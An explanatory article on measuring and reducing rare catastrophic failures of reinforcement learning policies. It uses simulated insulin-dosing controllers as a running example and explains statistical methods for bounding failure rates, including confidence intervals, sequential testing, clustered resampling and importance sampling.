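# Reducing rare catastrophic failures in reinforcement learning policies

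## What a rare catastrophic failure is, with insulin dosing as the example

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. Each time the program acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Researchers have used it to control robots, to play Go and video games, and to decide, in simulation, how much insulin a person with diabetes needs.

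A rare catastrophic failure is an irreversible harm that a policy causes even though it works well nearly every time. For example, a policy that sets insulin doses might give a fatal dose once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Standard training does little to prevent such failures because it aims for a high average score, which a very rare event hardly changes.

### The basic terms

*Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning defines the vocabulary that most papers share. The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is the world it acts on. A state is a complete description of the environment, and an observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent. At each step the agent takes an action according to its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. An episode, also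 called a rollout or trajectory, is one run of the policy from start to end.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most methods give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes that chance could produce.

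A training run is one complete training of a policy, from its random initial weights to the last update. Researchers usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during the run, and any checkpoint can be used as the final policy.

Training runs and episodes both involve randomness, which in a simulation is determined by a starting number called the seed. The training seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the exploratory actions. The environment seed determines the random events in an episode, such as when a patient eats and how far a sensor errs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares agents to laboratory rats in a maze. Changing the training seed is like using another rat of the same breed, while changing the environment seed is like testing the same rat on another day, with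 different light and a different grip from the researcher.

A failure can be rare among training runs, each with its own random seed, or rare among the episodes of a single trained agent. Patterson and colleagues trained many agents with DQN, a widely used algorithm, and saw occasional catastrophic failures in nearly every environment they tried. On a small grid with a cliff, a few agents learned to jump off immediately in every episode. Those agents always fail, so their failure is rare only among training runs. Discarding the bad runs solves that problem, but it doesn't help with an agent that behaves well for 100,000 episodes and then fails.

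### Why averages hide rare failures

Suppose that a policy earns 100 in every episode except one in 1,000, when it fails and the return is −1,000. Its average return is

(999 × 100 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 98.9.

Suppose a more cautious policy never fails and earns 98.5 in every episode. Training for the average favours the policy that sometimes fails, and would do so until the penalty for a failure exceeded 1,400. If the failure came once in 10,000 episodes, the penalty would have to exceed 14,900.

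Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a similar example with costs, which safety researchers often count separately from reward. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100, and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, has a mean cost of 10. It meets an average budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They also tested three training runs of constrained policy optimisation, a method meant to keep the average cost under a limit, on a simulated navigation task. The mean cost was 19 against the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. One episode in ten is not rare, but if there were fewer bad episodes, each could be far worse before the mean passed the budget.

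Irreversible outcomes are simpler to count than to average. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind score each episode 1 if a catastrophic failure occurs and 0 if not. The failure rate is the expected value of that score over all starting conditions and other randomness. The experimenter decides beforehand what counts as a catastrophic failure. In their driving simulator it was any collision with a wall, and for a simulated humanoid it was the head dropping below a set height. After 300,000 episodes of training, one humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

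The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. A car that causes an accident more often than once per 100 million miles would then be worse than no car, even if it drove faultlessly the rest of the time.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a rival definition in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They object that theorists usually measure an agent against the best possible performance, since an agent can fall short of that and still do good. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, typically far lower, is what they get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. Performance becomes more catastrophic as it falls from the baseline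 value towards the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline.

Comparing an agent's expected return with that of doing nothing works for an agent that would undo much of what people have built. It is less useful for rare failures, because they may barely lower the average. If doing nothing earns zero, the policy that averages 98.9 counts as beneficial despite its failures. Counting failures in each episode detects them, but someone has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophic.

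### The insulin study

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to dose it themselves. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages health over the years, while too much drives glucose low, sometimes quickly, and can lead to coma or death. A wearable sensor can report glucose every five minutes and a pump can deliver insulin, so a program can use the sensor's readings to set the pump's dose. Such systems have generally relied on the user to report meals.

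Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained policies to control blood glucose without meal announcements. Their 30 simulated patients (10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults) came from Xie's freely available software, *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose* (2018). The software reproduces the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials.

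The state of this environment is a set of 13 numbers inside the simulator, and the policy does not receive them. Its observation is the last four hours of noisy glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. Every five minutes it sets a dose, anywhere from nothing to roughly what the patient would need for a normal meal. The reward is minus a risk score for the glucose level b, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

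risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

The formula above corrects a misplaced bracket and an extra digit in the printed version, and it gives the values the paper's authors state, 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. The score is zero near 139 mg/dL and rises more steeply below that level, reaching about 84 at 40 mg/dL, compared with about 56 at 400. Because the reward is never positive, a policy could gain by ending the episode early, so Fox and colleagues added a termination penalty, a large negative reward for reaching dangerous levels. Their discount factor of 0.99 per step halves the weight of a reward roughly every six hours.

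The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains a policy (the actor) together with networks that estimate its expected return (the critic). It also rewards some randomness in the actions so that the policy keeps exploring. The networks are recurrent, so they process the four hours as a sequence and carry information from one reading to the next. This helps with unannounced meals, which show up only as a rise in glucose.

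The researchers trained a separate policy for each patient. Training from scratch took 300 rounds of 20 simulated days, or more than 16 years of data per patient. In a shorter variant, they took networks already trained on another patient in the same age group and fine-tuned them for 50 rounds. They repeated each method with three training seeds and tested every resulting policy on 100 ten-day episodes, using environment seeds that had not been used in training. Each method was therefore tested on 9,000 episodes, or nearly 250 simulated years. (In the paper, "training seeds" sometimes means the seeds of whole training runs and sometimes the environment seeds within one run.) An episode counted as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL at any point, a level from which Fox and colleagues considered recovery highly unlikely.

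For comparison, Fox and colleagues also ran conventional controllers. A PID controller, the most common basis of commercial systems at the time, computes the dose from the current distance from a glucose target, the accumulated past distance, and the rate of change. They tuned it for each patient. A basal-bolus rule imitates careful manual dosing by giving insulin at a steady background rate, plus an extra dose for each announced meal. A third controller combines the two.

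| Controller | Meals announced | Median risk score | Median time below 70 mg/dL | Failure rate per ten-day episode | Failures in 9,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | no | 8.86 | 1.98% | 0.12% | 11 |
| Policy trained from scratch | no | 6.50 | 0.73% | 0.07% | 6 |
| Policy fine-tuned from another patient | no | 6.83 | 1.04% | 0.22% | 20 |
| Basal-bolus rule | yes | 8.34 | 2.60% | 0.26% | 23 |
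| PID with meal doses | yes | 8.31 | 3.23% | 0.00% | 0 |
| Learned policy with meal doses | yes | 4.24 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 |

Fox and colleagues report the count of 20; the other counts are calculated from their rounded percentages. The learned policies' failure rates are for checkpoints that the researchers chose using a safety check. Failures were far more common without that check.

The fine-tuned policies had clearly lower median risk than the PID controller, but they failed catastrophically nearly twice as often. The PID controller with meal doses left patients with low blood sugar for the largest share of the time, yet it never had a catastrophic failure. So neither median risk nor time spent with low blood sugar can substitute for the failure rate.

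Six failures against eleven is weak evidence that training from scratch is safer than PID, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in three. That estimate also assumes the failures are independent, which may not hold because one virtual adult had the highest failure rate in experiment after experiment. The gap between 6 and 20 is harder to attribute to chance. A policy with access to the simulator's full state still failed once in 9,000 episodes, so hidden information does not explain every failure.

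### What the failure rate represents

The simulated patients eat on a partly random schedule and never in response to low glucose. A real person who notices the symptoms will usually eat or drink something sugary, so Fox and colleagues describe the failures as serious but manageable. In this respect, the failure rate overstates the danger to a real patient.

The threshold has the opposite effect, because 5 mg/dL is extremely low. The American Diabetes Association sets the threshold for the more serious of two grades of low glucose at 54 mg/dL, according to *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*. *Severe hypoglycemic coma with radiological evidence of hypoglycemic encephalopathy* reports that neurological symptoms can start at about 45 to 50 mg/dL, and that coma typically occurs with sustained or very deep lows, often under 30. Animal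 studies cited in *Hypoglycemia-Induced Irreversible Brain Injury* linked brain damage to average levels below 13. A simulated patient could therefore spend a whole night at 25 mg/dL without adding to the count. High glucose never adds to it either. For one virtual adolescent, the policies trained from scratch gave no insulin and left glucose too high 97% of the time, and none of that counts as catastrophic.

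The simulator may also be unreliable at 5 mg/dL. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, who develop it, acknowledge in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2014) that the 2008 version describes low glucose poorly. That version leaves out the strengthening of insulin's effect at low glucose, which would push glucose down further, and glucagon, the hormone that raises it again. These omissions have opposite effects on the simulated glucose, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. The researchers checked the 2013 revision's description of low glucose against 32 patients, whose glucose they lowered only to 50. A simulated reading of 5 is best taken as a sign that the controller has given far too much insulin, rather than as a prediction of a patient's actual glucose.

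The 2008 version also omits the daily rhythm of insulin sensitivity. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out that the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner in this version. With real patients, a policy would encounter situations that were absent from its training.

*Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a review of clinical trials, reports 19 cases of severe low glucose among 841 young people. This figure is not comparable to the 0.07%, because the patients could eat when they felt unwell and the count includes control groups.

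The rate can be used to compare controllers under the same conditions. It measures how often each controller, left alone for ten days, drives a simulated patient's blood glucose to a level that the experimenters treat as beyond recovery. Because the rate is defined over ten days, it would be higher over a longer period. If the risk stayed constant, 0.22% per ten days would come to about 8% per year.

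Researchers still test on this simulator. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a version with 30 patients and runs the final test on six that the policy did not train on. In the testbed of *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent recommends insulin or a meal, and the simulated patient may or may not comply, which restores some of the human behaviour that Fox and colleagues left out.

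### Where one can intervene

Designers can try to reduce the failure rate in five ways. They can change the reward to penalize failure more, change the objective to give the worst episodes more weight than an average does, and vary the situations the agent trains on. After training, they can select among checkpoints and runs with safety in mind. While the policy runs, a separate component can block dangerous actions. Fox and colleagues worked on the reward, the training situations and the selection. They did not give the worst episodes extra weight in the objective or place a component between the policy and the pump to block dangerous doses.

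## Estimating how often a policy fails

Testers estimate a policy's failure rate by running episodes and counting the failures, because they cannot determine the rate by inspecting the policy's weights. The count is usually small and often zero. Most of the effort goes into deciding which failure rates the count rules out.

### When a test ends without a failure

Suppose that a policy fails with probability p in each episode, independently of the other episodes. It gets through one episode safely with probability 1 − p, and through n episodes with probability

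(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a policy fails with a small probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is close to e^(−np). A tester who runs 1/p episodes, enough to expect one failure, therefore sees none about 37% of the time. Doubling the number of episodes reduces that chance to 13.5%. An appendix by Uesato and colleagues puts the chance after doubling above 50%, but their own formula gives 13.5%. Their humanoid agent fell once every 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than they used to train it, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

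The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a test without failures. The bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other machines, works out the bound for test sizes common in robotics. It is 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50.

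The table shows the number of episodes needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence. The third column is for testers who decide in advance to tolerate one failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes, no failure | Episodes, one failure | Simulated time with no failure, at ten days per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 82 years |
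| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 820 years |

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many episodes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion, the sort of target that applies to critical software, takes about three billion runs without a failure. Importance sampling, which tests dangerous situations more often and then corrects for the oversampling, can reduce the number of episodes needed.

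The insulin study shows how easily a large test can miss rare failures. The policies that Fox and colleagues fine-tuned from another patient failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day episodes, or 0.22%, but the researchers found no failures when they looked only at the first five test seeds. Five seeds for each of 90 policies (30 patients with three training seeds each) make 450 episodes, or more than 12 years of simulated data. At a failure rate of 0.22%, 450 episodes would contain one failure on average, and none about 37% of the time. Finding none supported only an upper bound of 0.66% on the failure rate, three times the rate in the full test. The researchers would have needed 15 test seeds per policy to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

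### When there are some failures

Twenty failures in 9,000 episodes gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, since another 9,000 episodes might easily produce 15 or 25. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the failure rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. Its upper end is the rate at which 20 or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which 20 or more would. Here the interval runs from 0.136% to 0.343%, or about one episode in 740 to one in 290. Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly. The more familiar intervals rely on a bell-curve approximation, which works badly for rates near zero.

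*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the upper confidence bound on the failure rate as an acceptance test for policies that a vendor supplies without revealing how they work. The buyer sets a maximum failure rate and accepts the policy only if the upper bound is no higher. For a maximum of 5% at 90% confidence, the buyer needs 45 episodes if none fail, 306 if ten fail, and 2,275 if 100 fail. Showing that the true rate is below the maximum takes more episodes when the observed rate is closer to it.

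Any such bound holds only under the conditions tested. GS and colleagues ran one policy for 10,000 episodes of a simulated navigation task, counting an episode as a failure if the agent missed its goal or exceeded a safety budget. The policy failed in 2.9% of episodes, with an upper bound of 3.3%, and passed the test. When they added moderate random noise to its observations, it failed in 39%. More episodes without noise would have narrowed the first interval but not shown how often the policy fails with noise.

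### Comparing two policies

Developers often want to know whether a change has made a policy safer, and that takes far more episodes than bounding a single rate. If the two policies have failure rates p₁ and p₂, each needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equally safe policies (5% significance). The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist (80% power).

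For failure rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the formula gives roughly 23,500 episodes per policy, or nearly 650 simulated years each at ten days per episode. The two policies would then have about 47 and 24 failures. A smaller improvement, from 0.15% to 0.1%, would take about 78,000 episodes per policy. These comparisons need so many episodes because the difference between two small failure counts must be large relative to the random variation in both.

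Even the insulin study was small by this standard. With 9,000 episodes per method, it had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 0.2% and 0.1%. The fine-tuned policies failed 20 times and the PID controller 11 times, but two equally safe methods would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

Ranking many policies by how often they fail is harder still. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid agent, taken from different points in training. By the end of random testing, 36 of the 50 had not failed, so the experimenters had no basis for choosing among those 36.

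### Stopping a test early

These calculations assume that the tester fixes the number of episodes beforehand. In practice, testers may be tempted to check results as they arrive, stopping if they are good and continuing if they are not. GS and colleagues recommend a similar approach, extending a test only while acceptance still looks feasible. Both practices weaken the guarantee if the bounds were designed for a fixed number of episodes.

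Suppose a policy fails in exactly 5% of episodes, and a buyer wants at most a 10% risk of accepting it. The buyer accepts the policy after 45 episodes if there have been no failures. Otherwise the buyer continues to 77 episodes and accepts it if there has been at most one failure, and if not, continues to 105 and accepts it if there have been at most two. Each check on its own keeps the risk below 10%, but the chance that the policy passes at least one of the three is almost 18%.

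A sequential test lets the tester check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate, while keeping the risk of a false positive within a chosen limit. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one for comparing two robot policies by their success rates. It also applies to policies trained by reinforcement learning, provided that each episode ends in success or failure. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false positive, and the method divides that risk among the possible stopping points. For each number of trials, it then computes which pairs of success counts are decisive enough to stop the test. When the researchers instead repeated a conventional test after every trial on simulated policies that were equally good, the false positive rate exceeded the intended 5%.

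The number of trials saved depends on how much the policies' success rates differ. In one simulated task, the policies succeeded 8% and 39% of the time, and the test could stop after 36 trials of each. In a block-stacking task, one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded in 3% of trials. The test then took 225 trials of each policy, out of a maximum of 500. Comparing policies that rarely fail is a similar problem, with success and failure exchanged.

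A later method drops the need for a maximum. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials they multiply it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and the old policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who bets on the new policy. If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop whenever the score reaches 20 and declare the new policy better, with a false-positive risk of at most 5%. On robot data this needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to rankings of several policies.

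The gain is limited when failures are rare. If r is 1 for a safe episode and 0 for a failure, the score changes only when one policy fails and the other does not, and each change can at most double it. The old policy must therefore fail at least five times, with no failures from the new one, for the score to reach 20. At a failure rate of 0.2%, five failures take 2,500 episodes on average.

Graded results, such as partial credit for an unfinished task, distinguished between the robot policies faster than success-or-failure results did. For insulin dosing, though, a quick comparison of average risk scores could favour the policy that fails more often, as might happen when comparing the fine-tuned policies with the PID controller.

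When estimating a single failure rate, testers can stop at any time if they use bounds that remain valid throughout the test. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, these bounds increase the number of runs by only a small factor.

### Episode length

Fox and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned policies on episodes of three days instead of ten. They counted 5 failures, compared with 20 in the ten-day episodes, and concluded that longer episodes lead to a higher failure rate, which is true of the rate per episode.

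Dividing the failures by time changes the comparison. The ten-day test covered 90,000 patient-days and the three-day test 27,000, which gives 2.2 and 1.9 failures per 10,000 patient-days. If the hazard (the risk of failure per unit of time) is constant, three-day episodes should have three tenths as many failures, or 6. The observed count of 5 is close to that, but it is weak evidence for a constant hazard because it is also compatible with a daily risk about twice as high as in the longer test, or about a quarter as high.

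If the hazard h is constant, the probability of failure within a time T is 1 − e^(−hT), so a daily rate can be converted to any episode length. The zero-failure bound can also be expressed as a rate. The 450 episodes without a failure covered 4,500 patient-days, so the upper bound is 3 failures per 4,500 patient-days, or about one failure per patient every four years.

The conversion is inaccurate if the risk changes during an episode. If a controller is most dangerous in its first hours, before it has a full record of past glucose and insulin, many short episodes would overstate the risk of long use. If a failure instead develops over a week of small errors, three-day episodes would be too short to include it. A report of failures per unit of time should therefore also give the episode length and, ideally, when in the episode the failures occurred.

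### When failures cluster

The 9,000 episodes came from only 90 policies, with 100 episodes each. A policy that has failed once is more likely than the others to fail again, because the same network is controlling the same simulated body. Fox and colleagues identify two children, one adolescent and one adult as the virtual patients most prone to catastrophic failure. However, the formulas so far treat the episodes as independent draws, as does the binomial test that Fox and colleagues used to compare failure rates.

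Clustering makes the estimate less certain than the number of episodes suggests. If each policy runs m episodes, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes of the same policy, then the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 100 episodes per policy, a correlation of 0.01 between episodes of the same policy nearly doubles the variance of the estimated failure rate, so 9,000 episodes give about as much information as 4,500 independent ones. Running more episodes of the same policies has diminishing returns, but adding patients and training runs continues to improve the estimate.

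Resampling, also called bootstrapping, gives an interval that reflects the clusters. For the insulin study it would go as follows:

1. Draw 30 patients at random from the 30, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each patient drawn, draw three of that patient's three training runs, again with replacement.
3. Draw 100 environment seeds with replacement and take the corresponding episodes. If all policies faced the same seeds, use one draw for all of them.
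4. Calculate the failure rate in the resulting 9,000 episodes.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the rates forms the interval.

The first step can change the interval considerably. Suppose the 20 failures had come from five patients with four each. Resampling only the patients would give an interval from 0.04% to 0.40%, compared with 0.14% to 0.34% under independence. If one patient had all 20 failures, the interval would run from 0 to 0.67%. That patient would have a failure rate of nearly 7% per episode and the other 29 would have had no failures, so the average of 0.22% would not describe any patient.

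Current evaluations of AI agents use similar methods. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) draws 200,000 resamples of whole tasks, and when it compares two methods, it uses the same tasks for both. *LEAF* (2026) tests whether AI models that control robots notice and correct their own failures. It has 40 tasks with three variants each. Its comparison between models treats the variants of a task as a group, because a model that fails one is likely to fail the others.

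Resampling does not help when there are no failures, because every resample also has none. A cautious alternative is to count patients instead of episodes. The learned policies with announced meals had no failures in 9,000 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 0.033% on the failure rate per episode if the episodes are independent. Counting by patient gives 0 out of 30, so up to 9.5% of similar patients could have at least one failure in a test of the same length. The first bound describes the average risk for these 30 virtual patients, and the second is the relevant one for patients outside the study.

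A patient would depend on a single policy, and the average over all policies may hide a bad one. Each policy in the study had 100 test episodes, so a policy that never failed in testing could still have a failure rate of about 3% per ten days.

The number of training runs matters too. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty shrinks as runs are added in *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. It fell quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, so they chose ten, with 128 test episodes for the final policy. This design is reasonable for the average reward and average cost they report, but far too small for estimating rare failures. A policy with no failures in 128 episodes could still fail 2.3% of the time, and if one training run in 20 went badly wrong, a set of ten would include no bad runs 60% of the time.

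### Separate episodes for choosing and for testing

Developers use validation episodes to choose among the many checkpoints from a training run. They must estimate the chosen policy's failure rate on separate test episodes, because choosing a checkpoint by its validation result biases that result.

In the insulin study, Fox and colleagues ran the current policy for ten days of validation after each round of training. They discarded every checkpoint that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL or rise above 1,000, and chose the one with the lowest risk score from the rest. Every chosen policy therefore had a validation failure rate of zero, however dangerous it was. A checkpoint that failed in 20% of ten-day episodes would still have passed 80% of the time. The fine-tuned policies' failure rate of 0.22% appeared only in the test episodes, which had new meals and new sensor noise. Picking the best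 of several training runs also makes the estimated failure rate too low.

Developers can easily lose this separation. If they see failures in the test episodes, change the reward and test again on the same seeds, they have used those episodes to make choices, and the next result will look better than it should. In a simulator this is easy to fix, because new seeds give new episodes.

A test run with new random seeds can still share conditions with training. In the insulin study, each policy was tested on the same virtual patient it was trained on, and Fox and colleagues had tuned their settings on three of the 30 patients. This suits a controller built for one person, but the measured failure rate applies only to new days for that patient, not to new patients.

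## Finding failures with fewer test episodes

Nearly all randomly chosen test episodes involve situations that the policy handles easily. Uesato and colleagues used a learned predictor of failure to choose their humanoid agent's starting poses, and typically found a fall within a few dozen episodes. The same predictor can reduce the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method that is excellent at finding a failure can be useless for estimating the probability of failure, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

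### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues separate the starting condition x, which the tester can set, from the other randomness in an episode. In the driving task, x is a track shape described by 12 numbers, and in the humanoid task it is a standing pose. The tester cannot control the other randomness, such as in the agent's actions, so the agent may fail from the same x on one attempt and not on the next. The failure predictor f(x) estimates the probability that the agent fails from x.

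A predictor needs many examples of failure to learn from, and a good agent supplies very few. During its training, however, the agent went through many weaker versions that failed far more often. The researchers used those episodes as follows:

1. For each training episode, record the starting condition, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training algorithm added to the actions.
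2. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very often. This left the last 150,000 episodes in driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.
3. Train a neural network to predict failure from the starting condition, the progress of training and the noise.
4. Set the progress and noise to the values of the finished agent. The network's output is then f(x).

The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the finished agent is, say, 100 times safer than an earlier version in every situation. A predictor trained only on the earlier version would give values 100 times too high, but it would still rank the situations correctly. This is enough because the search and the estimate depend only on the relative values of f.

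### Searching for one failure

The tester draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and calculates f for each, which takes almost no compute. The tester then runs the agent only on the candidate with the highest f, and repeats the process with new candidates until the agent fails. Drawing new candidates each time keeps the tester from repeatedly running a condition that f wrongly rates as the most dangerous. If f were perfect, the best approach would be to run the single most dangerous condition every time.

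In 2018, this approach reduced the median number of episodes needed to find one failure from 1,000 to 5 across five driving agents, and from 110,000 to 33 across five humanoid agents. The humanoid search took about six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing would have taken 77 hours.

A simpler method is to replay the starting conditions that caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to produce a fall, but for one of the five agents no replay produced one. An agent can learn to handle the exact situations in which it failed but remain unsafe in similar ones. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) also notes that well-trained agents generally pass such replays. A predictor can use the old failures to find new situations that resemble them.

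### Estimating the rate

An agent fails more often in situations that a tester chose for being dangerous, so the raw share of failures is far too high. Importance sampling corrects this by giving less weight to results from situations that the test over-represents. Let u(x) be the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use, q(x) its probability in the test, and t(x) the true probability of failure from x. The failure rate is then

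p = Σ u(x) t(x).

Each failure counts as u(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimate is the average over all test episodes. The expected contribution of one episode is

Σ q(x) × [u(x)/q(x)] × t(x) = Σ u(x) t(x) = p.

Since q cancels, the estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions of the test) for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. A poor predictor makes the estimate vary more from test to test but doesn't change its average.

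The best q is the one that makes the estimate vary least. Because the average is fixed, this means minimising the mean square of an episode's contribution. An outcome is either 0 or 1 and equals its own square, so the mean square is

Σ q(x) × [u(x)/q(x)]² × t(x) = Σ u(x)² t(x) / q(x).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can never be smaller than (Σ u(x)√t(x))². It reaches that minimum when q(x) is proportional to u(x)√t(x).

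The square root is needed because outcomes are random. If the starting condition fully determined the outcome, t would always be 0 or 1, so taking the square root would change nothing, and the tester should run only the conditions that fail. With random outcomes, if every situation has some chance of failure, sampling in proportion to t itself gives a mean square of exactly p, the same as random testing. The tester would see many more failures but gain no precision, because a failure in one of the rarely tested safer situations would carry a very large weight.

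In practice the tester doesn't know t, so they use f instead. The tester draws a starting condition from ordinary use, keeps it with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only on the conditions that remain.

Suppose that 99% of tracks are gentle and a car crashes on one in a million of them. The other 1% have a hairpin bend, and the car crashes on 9% of those. The failure rate is about 0.09%, or 0.0901% to four decimal places. With a perfect predictor, the test would look like this:

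| | Gentle tracks | Hairpin tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Share in ordinary use, u | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of a crash, t | 0.0001% | 9% |
| √t | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| u√t | 0.00099 | 0.003 |
| Share of test episodes, q | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| Weight of a crash, u/q | 3.99 | 0.0133 |

A test of 1,000 episodes would include about 752 hairpin tracks and 68 crashes, all of them probably on hairpins. The estimate would be 68 × 0.0133 / 1,000, or 0.090%. Its standard error, the typical distance from the true rate, is about 0.012 percentage points. A random test of the same size would average 0.9 crashes, with a standard error of 0.095 points, more than the rate itself. Random testing would need about 60,000 episodes to be equally precise. If the tester sampled in proportion to t instead, the test would include about one gentle track, and a crash there would count as 901 crashes.

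Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. They took the true rates from random tests of 5 million and 20 million episodes. The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed from 11,000 to 750 in driving and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid. These reductions, roughly 15-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those in the search for failures.

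The saving also depends on how much the risk of failure varies with x. If every starting condition were equally risky, the formula would give the same precision as random testing. In the insulin study, the patient's state at the start of a ten-day episode is probably a poor predictor of a failure on day seven, so a tester would have to include meals and sensor noise in x, which is possible in a simulator.

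### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

An unbiased estimate can still be too low in most tests. Suppose the car in the example crashes on one gentle track in 1,000, but the predictor still gives a chance of one in a million. The true failure rate is then 0.19%. The test still includes only about 248 gentle tracks, and 78% of such tests have no crash on any of them. Those tests give an estimate of about 0.09%, roughly half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 12% of the estimate. Most of the remaining tests have one crash on a gentle track and give about 0.49%. The average over all tests is correct, but a tester who runs only one will probably get an estimate that is too low.

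Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that this can happen in an extreme form. In their theorem, a system fails when a normally distributed quantity is either very high or very low, and the tester knows only about the failures at high values. If the system fails above 4 or below −3, and the test draws from a bell curve centred on 4, the estimated failure rate will settle near 0.003%, although the true rate is 0.138%. Only about one draw in 800 billion would fall below −3 and reveal the mistake, so running more episodes makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

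A tester can partly guard against this by checking the supposedly safe situations separately. In the car example, 248 gentle tracks without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 1.2% on such tracks, many times the overall estimate. Testing mostly on hairpins gives a precise crash rate for hairpins but doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed to show that gentle tracks are safe.

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of test episodes, but it helps little when the missed failures are too rare for random testing to find. They also designed the humanoid predictor to give higher values for poses unlike any in its training data, which makes it less likely to miss failures completely.

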